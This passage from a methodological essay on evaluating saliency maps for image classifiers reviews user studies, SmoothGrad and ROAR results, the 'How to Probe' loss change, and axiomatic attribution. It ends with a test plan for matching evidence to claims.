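Authors could skip the user study if a localisation score predicted how well people do the task with the map. Nguyen and colleagues correlated three such scores with the accuracy of people's decisions on individual images. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for intersection over union and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. For Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for extremal perturbations on both datasets, the correlations all fell between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between localisation and people's confidence in the model's prediction.

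These figures may somewhat understate the true relationship, because some of the images in Nguyen and colleagues' study may have had only two viewers per method. With so few viewers, accuracy on a single image is very noisy, and noise lowers a correlation. The study also used only images that the network had classified correctly, so "accuracy" here means how often people accepted a correct label. The correlations therefore can't show whether well-placed maps help people reject wrong labels.

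Colin and colleagues compared usefulness with the deletion score and found a weak relationship that was, if anything, negative. They conclude that more faithful maps aren't necessarily more useful. The result supports the narrower conclusion that deletion doesn't predict usefulness. Deletion is a questionable measure of faithfulness, since its ranking of methods changes with the replacement value, and the comparison included only six methods.

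### Experts and recent studies

The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* collected 68 user studies of saliency maps up to early 2024. Among the 47 that compared performance with and without maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures overlap because many studies had several conditions with different results. Maps helped most consistently when people had to detect a bias in the model. They rarely helped people classify the image themselves, even when participants were doctors.

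*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear exception. In the study, 48 Siemens factory workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects, and 113 radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. The outcome was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on images with a defect or lesion.

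| Group | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Radiologists | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |

The participants were experts doing realistic work, and the score-only condition isolates the effect of adding a heatmap. But there was no control map. The factory heatmaps marked places where a board differed from a faultless one, so they showed workers the suspected location of the defect, which the score didn't. Any tool that pointed to the defect might have helped as much, whether or not it explained the AI.

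The radiologists' gain came entirely from healthy X-rays. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the reported averages imply that accuracy on healthy images rose from about 68% to 77%. With heatmaps, radiologists followed more of the AI's correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues write that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers. The evidence on this point is weak in both experiments because, judging by its accuracy figures, the AI was wrong on only five images in each.

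*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled study whose results fit the older, mixed ones. It assigned 100 people to five groups and gave each person ten visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. The AI was right on six of the ten. People without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while the four groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an occlusion heatmap, a written explanation or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. With 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Abstract puzzles are also a hard case for heatmaps, because the difficulty is finding the rule that connects the panels.

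### Designing a study that can fail

The group without maps should see everything else the other groups see, including the prediction and any confidence score. Otherwise, help from the prediction would be counted as help from the map. Another group should see a control map. Comparing this group with the one that sees the real map shows whether people did better because of what the real map revealed or because the display made them look more carefully.

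The model also has to be wrong often enough for overall accuracy to reflect whether people catch its errors. Suppose it is right on 90 of 100 images. Without maps, people accept 80% of its correct predictions and overrule 60% of its wrong ones, so they get 72 + 6 = 78 images right. With a persuasive map, they accept 98% of the correct predictions and overrule only 10% of the wrong ones, so they get about 88 + 1 = 89 right. Accuracy rises by 11 points even though people catch only one of the model's ten errors instead of six. A study should therefore report results separately for images where the model was right and where it was wrong.

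Confidence is a poor measure of whether a map helps, because it can rise when performance doesn't. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer each puzzle alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Accuracy was 37.0%, 49.8% and 48.8%, and average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. People therefore became more confident only after seeing the explanation, when their accuracy didn't improve. Some of that increase may have come from seeing the puzzle a third time, since nobody got a third look without an explanation. In the TCAV team's experiment, people were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Confidence is useful to measure only if the study compares it between right and wrong answers, because a map that makes people surer of their mistakes does harm.

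Detecting a small effect takes many participants. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 8 points, and each group had roughly 30 people. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points would take about 250 people per group. More answers from each person only partly make up for having few people, so the 9,600 assessments that Senoner and colleagues collected from 48 factory workers are weaker evidence than the same number from a larger group would be.

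Simple studies with lay people are affordable. Kim and colleagues paid $70 for a study of Grad-CAM with 50 people, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one problem at about $50. Designing the tasks and the display takes most of the effort. Replacing the participants with a language model would be quicker, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model may predict the output from the input alone, in which case its success is not evidence about the explanation.

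### Usefulness or faithfulness first?

Researchers disagree about how much a user study can settle. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanations are valuable only if the people who use them can understand and act on them, and they want the field to evaluate usefulness for specific tasks. They also consider faithfulness necessary in most cases, though not sufficient, so they stop short of their argument's logical conclusion that usefulness is the only final test. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help someone, not research that aims to understand how networks work.

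The opposing argument is that a user study always tests a method together with the display, the instructions and the participants' expectations. For example, one model in HIVE explains a prediction through up to ten decisions. Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two because the full version had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Colin and colleagues consider it unfair to simplify some methods in this way, since complexity is part of what a study should measure. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid values that part-prototype models use to reach a decision. Heatmaps have a milder form of the same problem. The review of 68 studies cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at diagnosing fractures depended on the map's colours and level of detail.

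On this view, researchers should show that a map is faithful to the model, using tests that don't involve people, before they test whether it helps people. If people do badly with an unchecked map, the map may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to read. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, which supports the same order.

The two views fit different claims. An author who claims that a map helps radiologists has to test it with radiologists, and a deletion score can't replace that test. An author who claims only that a map shows which pixels affected the score doesn't need a user study, and a disappointing one wouldn't refute the claim. Success in a user study doesn't prove that a map is faithful to the model, although Colin and colleagues' design comes closer than most. If people who have seen the maps can then predict the model's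 output on new images without them, they have probably learned something true about the model, especially if a control map didn't help.

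## How much evidence should a simple new idea have to bring?

An idea that takes one line of code can be implemented in an afternoon, while a careful user study can take months. Few authors will run every possible test on such an idea, so they must choose which to run before publishing. Two simple ideas, from 2017 and 2025, came with very different amounts of evidence.

### SmoothGrad: pictures first, tests later

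SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. Smilkov and colleagues offered one measurement to support it. They changed an image in steps too small for a person to notice and plotted the derivative of the class score with respect to one pixel. The derivative fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every version correctly. They inferred that an average over nearby images is more meaningful than the gradient at a single one.

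The rest of Smilkov and colleagues' evidence came from looking at maps. They chose a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values by eye. They also subtracted the map for one object from the map for another in the same photograph, and judged by eye that SmoothGrad separated the two best. They relied on looking because no ground truth exists for a map, but Samek and colleagues had published a pixel-removal test two years earlier that doesn't need one. To their credit, Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the scattered pixels might matter to the network's decision, and they called for evidence for or against their explanation.

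Hooker and colleagues provided some evidence the next year. Been Kim is an author of both papers. They used ROAR, which trains new networks on images with pixels removed, to compare SmoothGrad with two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. The table shows the new networks' percentage accuracy when only the lowest-ranked or highest-ranked 10% of pixels remained. A good map gives low accuracy in the first case and high accuracy in the second.

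| Map | Birds, lowest 10% | Birds, highest 10% | Food, lowest 10% | Food, highest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.1 | 37.2 | 68.4 | 68.1 |
| Gradient | 56.1 | 57.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 64.6 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.4 | 55.3 | 8.3 | 73.1 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 55.0 | 15.7 | 74.2 |

Hooker and colleagues relied mainly on the lowest-ranked pixels. By that standard, SmoothGrad did worse than both a single gradient map and random, but its two variants did far better than random.

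The highest-ranked pixels complicate this verdict. SmoothGrad's top 10% of pixels preserved almost all of the 66.7% accuracy achieved on intact bird photographs, and so did its bottom 10%. This is probably because the ranking used signed scores, which put strongly positive pixels at the top and strongly negative ones at the bottom, and both kinds were informative. For ImageNet photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values, which make both kinds of pixel equally bright, so their pictures showed a different ranking from the one Hooker and colleagues tested.

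Hooker and colleagues report that the public SmoothGrad code squared the gradients by default, although the SmoothGrad paper doesn't describe this step. Anyone who ran the code and liked the maps may have credited the paper's formula for maps made with a different one.

SmoothGrad and its two variants can rank pixels in opposite orders. Suppose one pixel's gradients over four noisy copies are 4, −4, 4 and −4, and another's are all 1. SmoothGrad scores them 0 and 1, SmoothGrad-Squared scores them 16 and 1, and VarGrad scores them 16 and 0. The variants' success suggests that the fluctuations SmoothGrad averages away can help locate informative pixels. However, both variants tend to remove whole objects, and ROAR gives better scores for large holes even when they are placed at random.

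It is still unclear whether the noise that SmoothGrad removes from saliency maps reflects real features of the model. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses the method with about 50 noisy copies and describes this question as unsettled. Good pictures were enough to get SmoothGrad into use, but they couldn't show what it was removing.

### How to Probe: one small change, many tests

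In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) keep existing explanation methods and change how they train the classifier's last layer, leaving the rest of the network frozen.

Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves those probabilities unchanged but can change the saliency map. Suppose the last layer receives two features, fur and grass, each with a value of 1. The dog score is 2 × fur and the cat score is 0. If 3 × grass is added to both scores, the dog still leads by 2, so the probabilities are the same, but gradient times input for the dog score now assigns 3 to grass and 2 to fur.

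Gairola and colleagues show this with two final layers that always give the same probabilities as each other. On a grid of photographs, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) placed 65.7% of its positive scores in the correct tile with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

They propose training with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. In the example, adding 3 × grass would raise the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.95, which the loss would penalise.

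They tested this on convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ten explanation methods and three image collections. The networks had learned from labelled images, unlabelled images (as with DINO) or captioned images (as with CLIP). The table gives the percentage of positive scores in the correct tile for an ordinary ResNet-50. A uniform map would score 25%.

| How the network first learned | Explanation method | Usual loss | New loss |
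|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images (DINO) | LRP | 52 | 92 |
| Captions (CLIP) | LRP | 19 | 51 |
| Labels | LRP | 9 | 32 |
| Labels | Grad-CAM | 16 | 42 |
| Labels | Integrated Gradients | 14 | 28 |
| Labels | Gradient times input | 10 | 18 |

The gains are large, and classification accuracy changed by no more than 1.3 points in the reported comparisons of the two losses. But some of the improved maps are still poor. For example, the Integrated Gradients score doubled, to only 3 points above that of a uniform map.

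The team also used example images carefully. One figure shows six images per training method from the 10% that improved most, and the team disclosed this selection in the caption. The figure also shows 18 randomly drawn images beside them, with a red box around the one that got worse.

Another experiment replaced the single last layer with two or three layers. Specially designed layers called B-cos layers generally raised the localisation scores, while ordinary layers often lowered the grid score. The extra layers alone therefore can't explain the gain.

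The results have several limits. Grad-CAM and gradient times input didn't improve consistently on ordinary networks trained without labels. On ordinary transformers, the share of the map inside object boxes in normal photographs rose by at most 2.3 points and sometimes fell. The main text reports better pixel-deletion results for most explanation methods, but the appendix reports consistent gains on ordinary ResNets only for LRP. The paper also suggests that maps with high grid scores can be useful to end users, but localisation scores barely predicted usefulness in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

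The new loss also produces a different classifier, so the old and new maps could both be correct. A quick check would be to subtract the average of all the classes' weights from each class's weights in the old last layer. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and removes any shift shared by all the classes. If the maps then improved as much as they did with the new loss, the shared shift would be the cause, and nobody would need to retrain the layer.

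The evidence supports the claim that the new loss makes several kinds of map more specific to one class on many networks. The tests were also broad enough to show where that claim stops holding.

### Can axioms stand in for experiments?

Sundararajan and colleagues chose a different kind of evidence for Integrated Gradients. They argued that when a map looks wrong or scores badly, the cause could be a bad explanation method, a badly behaved model or strange effects from altering the image, and they could not think of a test that would separate the three. For example, their map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly also marked the leaf. A localisation test would penalise this even if the network had used the leaf. Ancona and colleagues repeat the argument and add that researchers therefore often end up just inspecting the maps.

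Sundararajan and colleagues instead listed properties that any good method should have. Sensitivity means that if an input differs from the reference in a single feature and the prediction also differs, that feature must get a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires identical maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every input. They also adopted completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference in output between the input and the reference, and linearity, which requires the map for a weighted sum of two networks to be the same weighted sum of their maps.

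Methods that add up gradients along a path are the only ones that can always satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and the rule that unused inputs score zero. Of these methods, only Integrated Gradients always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

Even so, the axioms leave some choices open. For example, a function might return the smaller of two inputs, min(a, b), with a = 1, b = 3 and a reference of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to a, while the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added, gives each input half. The Shapley value also satisfies the axioms if a method may average over several paths, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective".

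Some reasonable-sounding properties are also too strict for real networks. One is that the scores of any group of inputs, of any size, should add up to the change in output when that group is removed. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare all meet this requirement only if the model behaves linearly.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that satisfying axioms may not help with the questions people ask. With only one input, completeness forces the score to equal the difference in output between the input and the reference. All three models below give 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2:

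| Model's output between 0 and 2 | Score of x | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs steadily to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Reaches 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | No change |
| Reaches 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 | 1 | Output falls |

The score is the same each time, so it can't tell a user what raising x would do.

The main theorem extends this to models with many inputs and to every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. If a user tries to infer from a feature's score which of two behaviours the model has near the input, the rates at which they correctly recognise each behaviour add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin toss. The theorem assumes that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the possible models include a wide range of piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks do.

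A worst case may be rare among trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks per dataset and used each method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of numbers, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test changed one pixel at a time, so it doesn't show that the maps fail to identify important regions.

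*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. Its claim that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward is unfair, because they recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it, much as in the experiment that swapped the letters on X-rays.

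Sarpong and Commey still prefer axioms for comparing methods, because a proof about a method holds for every dataset. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, and it shows that these properties aren't enough. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

Axioms help define what a score measures. A proof of completeness shows that the map divides up a difference in output, but not that changing a highlighted pixel would change the prediction. The case for avoiding experiments is also weaker than it was in 2017, because known-answer tests now largely distinguish a bad model from a bad method by having researchers check the network before they score the map.

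### Publish early or test first?

One argument for publishing with little evidence is that other people will find the faults. Leavitt and Morcos, who want stricter standards, note that some researchers who exposed problems with saliency methods went on to design better ones, which later turned out to have serious problems too. They take this as a sign that iteration and replication are important.

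Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put clear goals and evaluation ahead of new methods, and they respond to three arguments against this. One is that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should discard them and explore instead of building foundations on them. They reply that foundations can be goals and tests for future methods, not just theorems about existing ones. Another is that quick methods give practitioners useful results sooner. They reply that careful groundwork can bring larger and more lasting gains.

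The strongest of the three arguments is a comparison with deep learning, where working methods came before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that progress in deep learning was easy to measure because predictions became more accurate, whereas explainability has no comparable measure. They are right that no single score tracks progress in explainability, but researchers can often recognise failure, as they did when Guided Backpropagation failed the weight test.

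SmoothGrad's history partly supports both sides. Publishing the idea early let other researchers study it and its variants. The ROAR study required training thousands of networks, but the original team could have run a basic pixel-removal test with very little work. It seems reasonable to leave tests that need so much computation to others, though much less so when a test is easy to run.

### Two checklists from 2026

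Moshkovitz and colleagues propose five questions to ask of an explainability paper. The table applies them to the two papers above.

| Question | SmoothGrad | *How to Probe* |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal precisely defined? | The formula is, but "visual coherence" is left to the eye | Yes, as the share of the map in the right place |
| Could an experiment refute the main claim? | Yes, but the authors left most of the testing to others | Yes, and some results went against it |
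| Does the paper test faithfulness? | No | Yes, with mixed results for pixel deletion |
| Does it describe a concrete use? | Only understanding models in general | Training a classifier on top of a frozen network |
| Does it test the method with its intended users? | No | No, it uses automatic scores |

A new method could miss some of these and still deserve publication. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that no single paper may meet all five, and they allow validated substitutes when a study with users isn't possible. They also want reviewers to treat a well-defined problem or a well-designed evaluation as a contribution in its own right. Researchers with simple ideas could then publish a good test of a modest method without making the method look more complicated than it is.

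Their survey suggests that the first question is often the hardest. Only 11% of the papers claimed to define explainability formally, far fewer than claimed to test faithfulness.

Sarpong and Commey's checklist has ten items and concerns what authors report. It follows from their view that every method of this kind depends on some of five choices:

| Choice | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? |
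| Reference | What is the input compared with? |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? |
| Conservation rule | What quantity is passed back through the network? |

The important choice in SmoothGrad is the noise. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging over noisy copies in effect explains a smoothed version of the model, so a higher noise level makes the explanation less local. They consider a map that changes with the reference image a problem only if researchers present it as the only correct map or don't say which reference they used.

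Reporting these choices takes a paragraph and no computing time, so even a short note can include them. But a complete report isn't evidence that a method works, because someone could describe every detail of a useless map.

### A plan for an invented method

Suppose a small team wants to replace SmoothGrad's average with a median. For each pixel, their method takes the absolute gradient in 20 noisy copies of the image and keeps the median. With only five copies, for example, a pixel with values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 9.5 has a mean of 2.0 but a median of 0.1. A pixel with a value of 1 in every copy has a mean and median of 1, so it ranks below the first pixel by mean but above it by median.

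This plan runs roughly from the cheapest test to the most expensive:

| Test | Rough cost | Stop if | Sentence a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim, settings and stopping rules | An hour | No result could contradict the claim | "The map shows the typical size of a pixel's effect near this image." |
| Run the code on f = 3a + b | Minutes | The scores aren't 3 and 1 | "The code gives the right answer on a model we can check by hand." |
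| Draw 50 images at random and print the maps beside SmoothGrad's | An hour | Nobody can tell the two apart | "On 50 random images, the maps look less speckled than SmoothGrad's." |
| Randomise the weights, and separately repeat the map with new noise | Hours | The pixel order survives random weights, or changes greatly with new noise alone | "The maps are repeatable and depend on the learned weights." |
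| Remove pixels, with ablations and control maps | A day | The median does no better than the mean of the same gradients or a blurred gradient map | "On this network, altering the top pixels lowers the class probability more than it does with SmoothGrad." |
| Plant a tag in the training images | A week | The maps mark the tag just as strongly for networks that ignore it | "The maps distinguish networks that rely on a visible tag from networks that don't." |
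| Repeat on other network designs and image collections | Weeks | The advantage disappears on most of them | "The advantage holds on these networks and collections." |
| Ask lay people to predict the model's output on new images | Weeks, mostly for design | They do no better than people who studied a control map | "The maps helped people predict this classifier." |
| Have experts do the real task | Months | They do no better than with the prediction and a control map, or catch fewer of the classifier's errors | "Radiologists missed fewer lesions with these maps." |

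The team should set numerical thresholds for the stopping rules before seeing any results. For pixel removal, they might require a lead of at least 2 percentage points over the mean on 2,000 images, with a 95% interval that excludes zero.

That test takes little compute. The median, the mean and the squared mean can all use the same 20 gradients per image. With three other maps for comparison, four levels of removal, both removal orders and three replacement values, the test needs 2,000 × 6 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 288,000 runs of the network. At 500 images per second, these take about ten minutes, plus the time to make the maps and fill in the missing pixels. ROAR with the same six maps, five levels of removal and three repetitions would mean training 90 networks.

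The plan leaves out localisation scores because the team doesn't claim that the method finds objects. The two studies with people are necessary only if the team claims the method is useful. If the method failed them, the team would have to drop that claim but could keep its claim about pixels.

Some failures should narrow the claim instead of ending the project. If the median beats the mean on convolutional networks but not on transformers, the authors can say so in the abstract. If it does better than the mean with black replacement pixels but worse with blended ones, they can claim only that it predicts the effect of turning pixels black.

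### Matching the evidence to the claim

A workshop note that presents an odd effect as worth studying could reasonably stop after the weight test. It should describe the maps as less speckled, not as more accurate. But the pixel-removal test takes only about another day, so leaving it out would need a good reason.

A conference paper that calls the method more faithful needs all the evidence up to and including the tests on other networks. This requirement is the same for a simple idea but easier to meet, because a method with one new part needs only a few ablations, while one with five parts may need dozens.

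A tool for finding unknown shortcuts needs more than the planted-tag test, because its users won't know what to look for. Researchers should plant several kinds of shortcut, including some as hard to see as a slight background blur, and give the maps to developers who haven't been told about the shortcuts. The study should also include normal networks, so that false alarms count against the tool.

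A claim of clinical use needs the most evidence. The authors should still test faithfulness, but they should also test the map with clinicians on the actual task, at more than one hospital, and report results separately for the classifier's right and wrong predictions. The study also needs enough classifier errors to show whether doctors catch them. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of X-rays, a random set of 100 will contain only about five errors, which is far too few. Getting about 50 would take 1,000 random X-rays or a set chosen to include more errors. If the authors use a chosen set, they have to say so, because overall accuracy on it won't match accuracy in the clinic.
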